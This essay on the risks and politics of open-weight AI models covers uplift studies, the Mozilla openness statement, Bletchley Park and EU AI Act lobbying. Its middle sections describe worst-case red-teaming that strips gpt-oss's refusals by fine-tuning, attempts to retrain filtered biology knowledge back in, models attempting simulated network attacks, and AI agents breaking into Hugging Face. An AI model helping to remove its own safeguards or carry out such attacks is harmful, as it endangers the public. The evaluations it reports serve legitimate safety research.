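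Kapoor and colleagues' test has shifted much of the debate from what a model can say to how much risk its release adds, which is an improvement. But the test covers only part of the case for limits. They left out takeover by AI systems, which they called speculative, and said the test cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. It also does not set how much added risk a developer should accept in return for the benefits.

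Small marginal risks can also add up over successive releases. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Seger and colleagues avoided this problem by defining danger in absolute terms. They wrote of "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones because a dangerous model remains dangerous after better ones surpass it.

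The hacking example also shows how quickly an answer can go out of date. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 per attack. The experimenters were not criminals, and software companies can respond by shipping fixes faster, but the result weakens the 2024 assumption that better models would not help attackers much more than defenders.

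### Evidence on biological weapons

The best-known early experiment came from RAND, an American research organisation. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of experts to play malicious groups planning an attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). According to a summary on the website AI CERTs, each team had three people and up to 80 hours, and judges rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans made with a model's help scored 0.22 points lower on average than those made without one.

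LeCun's side could reasonably cite this result in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cited it, alongside a second study, as evidence that language models did not significantly improve access to the information an attacker would need. But Walsh (2024) counted only 15 groups of three and warned against treating either study as conclusive. With so few teams, a difference of 0.22 points could easily come from who was on which team. The experiment also compared a chatbot with the internet, not an open model with a closed one, and it used models that are now very old.

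OpenAI ran a more demanding study in 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model. Developers had usually tested the version they planned to release, for instance by counting how often it refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that a determined attacker would change the model first. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They removed almost all its refusals without reducing its general abilities, then trained it further in each field.

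OpenAI researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The extra training hardly improved its hacking, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

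OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that its safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level. OpenAI was judging its own product, so some caution is warranted. But Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same extra training, so their comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. I think this is the best available evidence that a company could publish a capable model in 2025 without adding much biological risk.

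The study does not support open release in general, as its researchers said. They warned that a series of open models, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a High or Critical level without any single large step. They added that even small open-weight models might cross the High level if progress continued at the same pace.

### Building safeguards into the weights

Most of the case for limits depends on attackers being able to remove a model's safeguards once they have the model. Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, after the model has learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried keeping the material out from the start. They trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first filtered out documents that contained terms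 linked to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the main training data in the strictest version.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, but largely failed. Attackers can usually undo earlier kinds of safeguard within several hundred steps. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

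This supports open release, because it suggests that a developer can publish a model that is hard to turn into a biology adviser. But the models had only 6.9 billion weights, about a tenth as many as the largest version of the first LLaMA, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than practical skill. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was included in the prompt, as a search tool would do. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined supplying this information with further training. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information with a search tool hardly needs the model. That is true of a weak model, but a strong one can explain and combine what it finds.

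Partial filtering seems to achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that reduction, and found no substantial difference in the models' performance on biology.

The most prominent recent attempt concerns hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal offset about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain from Moonshot's other improvements.

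Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up performance that its customers might have wanted. But the figures suggest that hacking is harder to filter out than biology, probably because a model that writes and debugs ordinary software well has already learned most of what an attacker needs. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so anything the base had learned about attacks may still be there. The 81% also applies only to the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone tried to train the missing skill back in.

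### How far open models trail closed ones

New abilities usually appear first in closed models. The delay before open models match them gives defenders time to prepare, and several groups have tried to measure it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open model's score and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI did something similar with its own capability index. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that Epoch AI built for the purpose. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, some with private questions.

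| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
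| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open models look closest to closed ones on public tests, whose questions developers can see and train for, so the private test results may be a better guide to ability. All these figures also leave out closed companies' unreleased models. Even so, the delay is well under a year on every measure, but it has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. In hacking, though, AISI found that the delay had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been for most of 2025.

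The danger from open models can grow even if their delay behind closed models stays constant. If closed models reach some dangerous ability in April and open models trail by six months, anyone can download that ability in October. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At a delay of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November, though AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict this.

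A test of Kimi K3, an open model, suggests that open models take longer to match the largest advances. AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, asked models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. The network had no one defending it, so a real attack would be harder. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so a criminal may find it more useful than a more capable closed model that refuses.

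AISI also estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Defenders get the same benefit from open models, which they can run privately. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos has the stronger argument about hospitals. But the Hugging Face case shows that taking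 open models away would also weaken some defenders, and the agents in that attack used a closed model.

In the table, the best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months ahead of the best American one, which is another difficulty for supporters of limits. If the United States alone stopped its companies from publishing strong models, attackers could download Kimi instead. American limits might still slow Chinese developers, whom US officials accuse of training on the output of closed American models. According to The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. But limits can't keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's reach without China's agreement.

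### Current models and stronger ones

For the open models of 2023 to 2025, the evidence mostly favours LeCun's modest position. RAND found no sign that early chatbots helped people plan biological attacks, and when OpenAI tried to make its own open model dangerous, the result added little to what was already available. Fake sexual images are a serious exception, though a limit on the most capable language models would not have prevented them.

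OpenAI and Anthropic decided in mid-2025 that their best closed models might need extra protection against biological misuse. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months, they would have reached the same general ability by about the middle of 2026, and no one can impose that protection on them. Either the two companies were too cautious or the world is now taking a risk they thought unwise. As of December 2026, the available studies cannot settle which, because the best of them tested a model from August 2025. The evidence on hacking is more recent and more worrying, since open models can now carry out long parts of an attack and Moonshot's filtering removed only a small part of its model's hacking ability.

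For much stronger models, the argument from irreversibility is hard to rebut. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus, no existing safeguard would reliably hold once its weights were public, and good defensive uses would not make up for the deaths. LeCun comes close to granting this when he says that future systems are "a different story". The remaining dispute is over how to recognise such a model in time. OpenAI's study offers a practical answer that falls well short of a ban. Before publishing the weights of a leading model, a developer would have to try to make it dangerous and let outsiders check the result. OpenAI did the first part voluntarily, but a rule requiring it would still conflict with LeCun's demand that governments not regulate research and development.

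## The October 2023 joint statement and the Bletchley Park summit

Governments, companies and researchers argued over open models at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The day before it opened, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. LeCun signed it, and so did many people who usually criticise companies like Meta. The text was much milder than LeCun's own public statements, which is probably why they could all sign it.

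### Mozilla's initiative

Mozilla is the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. The first two names on its statement are Camille François of Columbia University and Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation. The statement does not mention the summit, but the news site DistilINFO reported that the summit had prompted it. *A Third Way on AI*, which Surman wrote with a fellow signatory a week later, supports this report. They wrote that the summit had started from concerns about existential risk, and that some people were using such fears to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI. Mozilla also had a commercial interest in the issue, because its venture Mozilla.ai was working on open-source AI.

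LeCun shared Surman's worry and put it more strongly. NBC Chicago reported his warning that rival laboratories' plans would lead to open-source AI being "regulated out of existence", in the same week that he accused those laboratories of seeking regulatory capture.

More than four in five of the statement's signatories joined in about a week, while the summit was in the news. The technology newsletter Dupple (2023) counted LeCun and about 70 others at the start. Wodecki (2023), in *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*, put the number at about 150 on 2 November, and Mozilla reported more than 1,500 on 7 November. The total had passed 1,800 by the time Mozilla published *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* in 2024, and the statement's page showed 1,821 in late 2025.

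### What the signatories agreed to

The statement is about 350 words long. Its signatories concede that open models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and unprepared developers can deploy them badly. They argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

The first half of that answer is correct, since criminals do misuse closed models, but it does little to settle the dispute, which is about how much danger open release adds and whether anyone can undo it. The signatories did not mention that a developer cannot recall published weights. They also gave no example of scrutiny making AI safer. Mozilla offered one a week later, pointing out that open-source developers had caught critical bugs in the tools people use to build AI. But those bugs were in ordinary code, not in a model's weights, where faults are much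 harder to repair.

In the best-known passage, the signatories describe the idea that tight proprietary control is "the only path" to protection from large-scale harm as "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Few people held that view so absolutely. Seger and colleagues, who made a careful case for limits that autumn, wanted staged release and deeper access for selected researchers. They could have accepted this passage without changing their minds about the most capable models.

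The signatories warn that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition, but they don't say which kind is wrong. LeCun could take the phrase to mean any rule on research and development, while a campaigner against big technology companies could take it to mean rules those companies had helped write.

The statement asks for investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", with three aims:

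1. Independent researchers should be able to study what AI can do and what harm it causes.
2. The public should be able to hold developers to account, partly because regulators would have tools to monitor large AI systems.
3. New companies and organisations should find it easier to enter the field.

The second aim fits poorly with LeCun's rule that governments should regulate products, not development. A regulator who monitors large AI systems will want to know about them before they are used in products such as medical chatbots or search engines. LeCun may have seen no conflict, since he had told the Senate in September that he welcomed work on testing standards. But the aim is closer to what he told senators than to what he wrote on X.

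The signatories do not ask for open models to be exempt from any law. The statement mentions no bill and does not contain the word "weights". The signatories say they hold different views on "how open source AI should be managed and released". A signatory could support compulsory safety tests before the release of any large model, open or closed, without contradicting the statement.

### Who signed

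The statement's page lists 82 signatories, most with an affiliation. The table groups some of them by what they stood to gain or were already campaigning for.

| Interest | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Publishing or hosting open models as a company | Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau (Meta); Arthur Mensch, Cédric O and Charles Gorintin (Mistral AI); Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite (Hugging Face) |
| Investing in AI companies | Anjney Midha (Andreessen Horowitz); Andrew Ng (AI Fund) |
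| Building open models outside large companies | Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron (EleutherAI); Luca Soldaini (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Defending open software, open knowledge and digital rights | Stefano Maffulli (Open Source Initiative); Jimmy Wales (Wikimedia Foundation); Corynne McSherry (Electronic Frontier Foundation); Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology) |
| Holding large technology companies to account | Amba Kak (AI Now); Joy Buolamwini (Algorithmic Justice League); Deborah Raji (UC Berkeley); Marietje Schaake (Stanford) |
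| National policy | Jean-Noël Barrot, French digital minister; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister; Bruno Sportisse (Inria, France's computing research institute); Anne Bouverot (École Normale Supérieure) |

Only seven of the 82 signatories on Mozilla's list came from Meta, Mistral or Hugging Face, which makes it hard to dismiss the statement as company lobbying. Another eight had ties to Mozilla. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft as an affiliation. Bengio and Hinton are not on the list, but it includes two researchers from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

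Meta and its critics were allied by a shared dislike of concentrated power, but they meant somewhat different things by it. At the summit, Kak complained of "a complete industry capture of this conversation", according to TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). LeCun had said much the same about the heads of three rival companies. Kak was talking about the whole technology industry, in which Meta is one of the largest firms, and she feared regulation that would entrench it further. If governments left open models alone but did nothing about Meta's size, LeCun would get most of what he wanted and Kak very little.

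The French signatories were few but important. Barrot was a serving minister in a government that sent a delegation to Bletchley Park, so LeCun's side had a supporter there who could influence policy. Bouverot later became President Macron's envoy for the Paris summit. Their signatures do not show that LeCun had persuaded them, since France had its own reasons to support openness once Mistral was publishing the weights of its models.

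### Where Mozilla parted from LeCun

Mozilla called for well-designed regulation, open markets and open source in *A Third Way on AI*, published on 7 November. It agreed with LeCun on some practical points. It opposed licensing for large language models and quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued that licences would increase concentration and might make AI riskier. It also thought that governments acting on speculative fears might block the benefits of open source.

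Mozilla went considerably further than LeCun on regulation. It wrote that any framework should protect people from harm and make companies answer for the harm they cause. It criticised the summit for relying on self-regulation by AI companies, which it said "isn't really governance at all". It welcomed President Biden's executive order, signed on 30 October. According to TIME, the order required companies to notify the US government when they trained potentially dangerous models, and to share the results of safety tests before making the models public. These requirements applied to AI development, whereas LeCun had told the Financial Times less than two weeks earlier that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive.

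Mozilla's competition policy was also uncomfortable for Meta. Mozilla wanted governments to enforce competition law early and to adopt rules that restrain dominant firms in advance. It cited as a warning how quickly social media platforms had bought or shut down their competitors in the previous decade. It did not name Meta, but most readers must have thought of it. Mozilla added that open source is not a panacea and that companies can twist it to consolidate their power.

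The day after *A Third Way on AI* appeared, Surman made a written submission to a US Senate forum. *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023) covered privacy protection and legal liability for AI. These subjects had little to do with protecting open models from the state, and they suggest how different Mozilla's priorities were from Meta's.

The views of Ng, the investor who had co-founded the Google Brain research team, were closer to LeCun's. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he told political and business leaders that governments should neither outlaw open-source software nor pass rules that stifle its development. The joint statement contains no such demand. Some signatories therefore wanted less regulation while others wanted better regulation, and both groups could accept the phrase "the wrong kind".

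### LeCun at the summit

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Meta among the organisations expected to attend, but does not name the people they would send. DW named LeCun among the technology leaders at the summit. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described the participants in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that Meta had argued the optimistic case "in force", with LeCun as its scientist and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, as its politician.

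Before the meeting, Clegg compared public fear of AI with earlier panics about video games and bicycles and warned against calling for regulation too soon (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). DW quoted Bengio taking nearly the opposite position, that companies should have to show a model was safe before governments allowed them to build it.

Other supporters of open models joined LeCun at Bletchley Park, and they were better represented there than some later complaints suggested. The government's list includes Mozilla, Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, AI Now, Columbia University and the Center for Democracy and Technology, all of which had people among the signatories. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most civil society groups that had come to Britain for the summit gathered at the British Library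 because they had not been invited.

### What the roundtables concluded

Participants spent the first day in eight closed discussions. The government published notes of them the same day, after going over the main points with each chair, and stressed that the notes were not UK policy. Nobody voted on the contents. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) mentions open models seven times, but two of those mentions only describe what a discussion was meant to cover. One of the two concerns the discussion on national policy, whose agenda included "approaches to open-source AI models" but whose published conclusions do not mention the subject.

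The clearest conclusion came from the roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its members acknowledged that open models help with transparency and research, but noted that nobody can withdraw a model with dangerous capabilities after releasing it. They thought this deserved "particular concern" because of the potential for misuse, and asked for an open discussion to balance risks and benefits.

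The joint statement of the day before had not answered this argument, and the members of Yi's table were right, as Meta had tried and failed to recall the first LLaMA that spring. Their concern was less well founded if they meant the models available at the time. CSIS reported general scepticism about open models at the summit and said it seemed to be aimed "almost entirely" at Llama 2, which has caused no known catastrophe.

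ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported Yi's closing remarks, in which he said that his generation of computer scientists had benefited greatly from Linux and other free software, but that large AI models raised the question of whether the open-source approach could continue. By contrast, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology and a member of its official delegation, called for countries to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies publicly available "under open-source terms". He was concerned with the influence of developing countries, which is also one of LeCun's themes.

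Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the scientists' table, whose members said that researchers should discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", the summit's most quoted remark on the subject. They also said that the size of the model matters. Some of the other views in their notes were close to LeCun's. They thought that current models were "not the answer", called for new designs that engineers would make safe from the start, and warned against the kind of concentration of power that had happened with the internet. The notes name only the chair, so it is impossible to tell whether LeCun was at the table.

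The same scientists wanted AI systems to have off switches that nobody can remove. With current methods, a model with published weights cannot have such a switch, because people who run the model on their own machines can leave the switch out.

Accounts differ on how much agreement there was. Cuéllar (2023), who chaired the table on international cooperation, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that most participants from the AI safety community recognised serious risks in completely open models, while "a few puritans" defended open-source orthodoxy. He granted that more accessible models might help stop a handful of companies from accumulating economic power.

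Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advised the British government on AI, heard "no real consensus" at the tables she joined. She said the arguments for open source were "a bit like saying anyone can have a gun", but that "all the power goes to the big companies" if governments banned it. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told TIME that the summit had not allowed enough time for the details. But she found considerable agreement in her discussions that people should stop treating release as a choice between fully open and fully closed.

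These accounts can be reconciled. Most participants probably thought that a sufficiently capable open model would be dangerous, as Cuéllar says. Hall and Whittlestone were describing the next question, what governments should do about that danger, on which the summit made almost no progress. Cuéllar's word "puritans" is a little unfair to the signatories of the joint statement, which conceded the risks.

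### Dowden's "very high bar"

The host government did support LeCun's side. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Politico that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". Wodecki reported that Dowden took this position because he wanted AI to spread around the world, including to developing countries. Dowden also mentioned start-ups that had reached valuations of more than a billion dollars within months by building on open source.

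Dowden's "high bar" for restricting open source favoured open models, but it did not rule out restrictions. Some future model might meet that bar, so a person who feared only the most dangerous releases could have agreed with him. He was also speaking to a journalist, and no summit document repeats the phrase. The remark is still evidence of the host government's attitude. His colleagues were holding a summit on the dangers of advanced AI, and he evidently did not think those dangers yet justified restricting open source.

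### Meta and Mistral join the testing session

The summit produced two agreements. The British government opened the first day by announcing the Bletchley Declaration, in which twenty-eight countries and the European Union recognised short-term and long-term risks from AI and gave developers of powerful systems responsibility for making them safe. The Declaration does not deal with open release. The second, on testing new models, came on the final day and involved ten governments, the European Union and ten companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Meta and Mistral among the companies, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others.

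The participants agreed that developers should assess new models for dangerous capabilities before and after deployment. They said governments had a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested the models too. The agreement was voluntary and, as Martin observed, short on detail. Even so, two companies that published their weights had accepted in principle that testing should come before release. LeCun had told the Senate much the same thing, and this part of his position is the easiest to combine with rules on the most capable models.

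The agreement does not distinguish between open and closed models, although testing after deployment is much less useful when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Testing before release therefore matters far more for Meta than for OpenAI. Participants at Yi's table had made the underlying point a day earlier, but those in the testing session did not apply it.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that companies had agreed to give governments early access to their models. TIME noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised this in June, and that Sunak did not say whether governments would receive the weights or only be able to send requests to the models. The published account of the session contains no such promise by any named company, so it is unclear whether Meta and Mistral had agreed to anything beyond the general principle.

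### Whether the statement changed anything

There is no good evidence that the joint statement altered any decision at Bletchley Park. It appeared one day before the summit, too late to influence the agenda, which already included open-source models. Neither the government's notes on the roundtables nor the accounts by Martin, Cuéllar and CSIS mention it, although all three accounts discuss Meta or open models. Dowden's remark expressed a similar view, but nobody has shown that he had read the statement. Meta could also make its own case at the summit through LeCun and Clegg.

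There was also no proposal to restrict open models for the signatories to defeat. TIME reported that officials did not try to agree on enforceable limits of any kind. The absence of such limits from the Declaration is therefore little evidence of the strength of LeCun's side. The closest thing to an official finding on open release was the warning against it from Yi's table.

Biden ordered a public consultation on open models on 30 October 2023, the day before the joint statement appeared, so the statement did not prompt it. The consultation eventually led NTIA to recommend, in July 2024, against restricting the open models then available. Some of the statement's signatories tried to influence the result. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent a letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over regulating the publication of open models,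 according to Mozilla (2024). NTIA's recommendation resembles this advice, but many other people and organisations answered the consultation, so the resemblance does not show that the letter led to the recommendation.

The statement's clearest effect was on its signatories. In 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together experts on AI openness, including several signatories, to work out what openness should mean for AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues) sets out the result and lists LeCun among the contributors. It describes how each component of a model can be more or less open, without prescribing how open it should be. Mozilla noted that some people in the field favoured releasing models in stages, a more cautious approach than LeCun's later that year, when he demanded at the Security Council that foundation models be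 open. Mozilla and Columbia met again in November 2024 as part of the official preparations for the Paris summit.

At Bletchley Park, Sunak chose Bengio, LeCun's opponent, to lead an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. That decision gave Bengio a lasting influence on the debate about open models. The reports have since accepted several of LeCun's points about the value of open weights, but governments have read Bengio's version of those points.

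## How the EU came to exempt open models from some of its AI rules

While the participants at Bletchley Park discussed open models in general terms, the European Union was negotiating binding rules for them. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each adopt their own version, and the three settle the final text in closed negotiations called *trilogues*. The whole process took more than two and a half years for the AI Act. France, which had argued in 2022 for imposing duties on the developers of general-purpose AI, opposed such duties by late 2023. LeCun's part in the outcome is hard to judge without considering why France changed its position.

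### France brings general-purpose AI into the law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, and its supplier had to meet safety requirements. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer did not have to meet several of these requirements, as the Mozilla Foundation later pointed out. If a small firm built a recruitment tool on a large company's model, and the tool scored women lower because of something in the model's training data, the small firm would be responsible for the fault even though it had never seen the data.

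Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, wanted to write this arrangement into the law. Under its draft Article 52a, releasing a general-purpose system did not by itself trigger any duties. A company that put the system to a regulated use became legally responsible for it, whether or not the system was open source. LeCun would campaign for a very similar rule in 2023.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and deleted the article. The replacement, in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, placed duties on developers whose general-purpose systems others might use for high-risk purposes. They would have to manage risks, meet standards for training data, keep technical documentation available for ten years and help firms that built on their systems to comply. Its definition of these systems expressly included those released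 as open-source software. Open Future, a European think tank that supports digital openness, drew attention to the change the same day in *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). National officials discussed it on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

The French text had two exceptions. The first let a developer avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and took steps to prevent further misuse once it learned of a pattern. That would have suited closed developers better, since a company can do little about misuse once it has published its weights. The second covered small and medium-sized companies, which would have included a start-up like Mistral, not yet founded at the time, but not Meta.

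The Council adopted a vaguer version at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the difficult decisions to the Commission, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, wrote that before this, large technology companies had pushed intensely to shift responsibility to the firms that use their systems.

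### Parliament includes open models

ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, as *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) observed. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk any system that wrote complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. By contrast, the AI Now Institute and researchers from several other organisations argued in a brief that the law must not exempt general-purpose AI. Amba Kak, who helped lead the brief, signed the joint statement on openness alongside LeCun that autumn.

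Parliament settled on a separate category for foundation models, whose developers would have duties under a new Article 28b. They would have to show the authorities how they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Independent experts would test the models. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training.

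The text that Parliament passed on 14 June exempted most open-source AI components, but Bjarnason's *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models* quotes the next sentence, "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models". Llama, or a model built by volunteers, would therefore have been subject to the same requirements as GPT-4.

### The executives' letter

LeCun had put his views to President Macron six days before that vote. Bloomberg's *Macron Polishes France's AI Agenda in Meeting With Meta, Google* (2023) reported that he was among the experts who met Macron and the finance and digital ministers at the Élysée Palace on 8 June. The other guests included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and a research director from Google, and the AI Act was among the subjects they discussed. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and Macron's office did not comment, but LeCun said the following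 week that he had advised the president, so there is little reason to doubt that they met.

On 30 June more than 150 executives, investors and researchers asked the EU to revise the law. Corporate Europe Observatory names Airbus chairman René Obermann, investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg and Cédric O as the initiators. O had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was now an adviser to Mistral, whose three founders all signed. LeCun was the only signatory to list Meta as an affiliation, and nobody on the list came from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI.

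The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". It predicted that innovative companies would leave Europe and investors would withdraw. It proposed that the law state broad principles and that a body of experts apply them, adjusting the details as the technology changed.

It is an odd document for LeCun to have signed. It does not mention open source. The signatories argued that Europe needs powerful models of its own to compete, and a company with closed models could have endorsed all of it. They also wrote that safety testing before new models are introduced, and a duty of care in developing them, "must be enforced". LeCun's own rule excluded a legal duty of care in development, so by signing, as in the Senate that September, he accepted more regulation than he did on X.

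The argument about costs was stronger for small companies than for most of the signatories. In an interview for *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023), Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, said that companies like Google had "an armada of lawyers" and that start-ups would bear the burden. The heads of Renault, Siemens and Heineken's owners would not have struggled with the paperwork for training a language model, but they might have had fewer suppliers to choose from.

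### What open-source developers asked for

Developers of open models made a different request on 26 July. In a joint paper, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, the German non-profit LAION and Open Future welcomed rules for foundation models but asked for changes to some of them. They objected to requirements that only a large company could meet, such as a formal quality management system and ten years of record-keeping. They argued that these requirements would deter open-source developers and strengthen the companies that already dominated the field.

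Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes an alternative in which every foundation model released in Europe would have to meet basic requirements on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The heavier duties in Article 28b would apply only to models in commercial use. The list of requests EleutherAI published also included a promise that developers could share components in public repositories without falling under the law, and a research exception allowing limited testing in real conditions.

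The group said it was not asking for a full exemption for open foundation models. Its members thought a well-run open-source project would document its work anyway, so requiring documentation would take little extra effort. Stability AI, which publishes image models, also proposed amendments to Parliament's text because it feared the law might unintentionally stifle small developers. This position was more practical than the executives' letter because it identified the duties that caused trouble and the developers who could not meet them.

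### Lobbying on the closed negotiations

Meta also lobbied on its own behalf, sending national governments a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' four-column working paper. That paper sets the Commission, Parliament and Council texts side by side and uses the last column for what negotiators have agreed. Meta put its own wording for dozens of articles in that column. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the document from the Swedish government. The Observatory's account does not connect LeCun to the document.

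The Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry attended 84, civil society 12 and academics one. The counts do not show who influenced the officials, but civil society and academics had fewer opportunities to do so.

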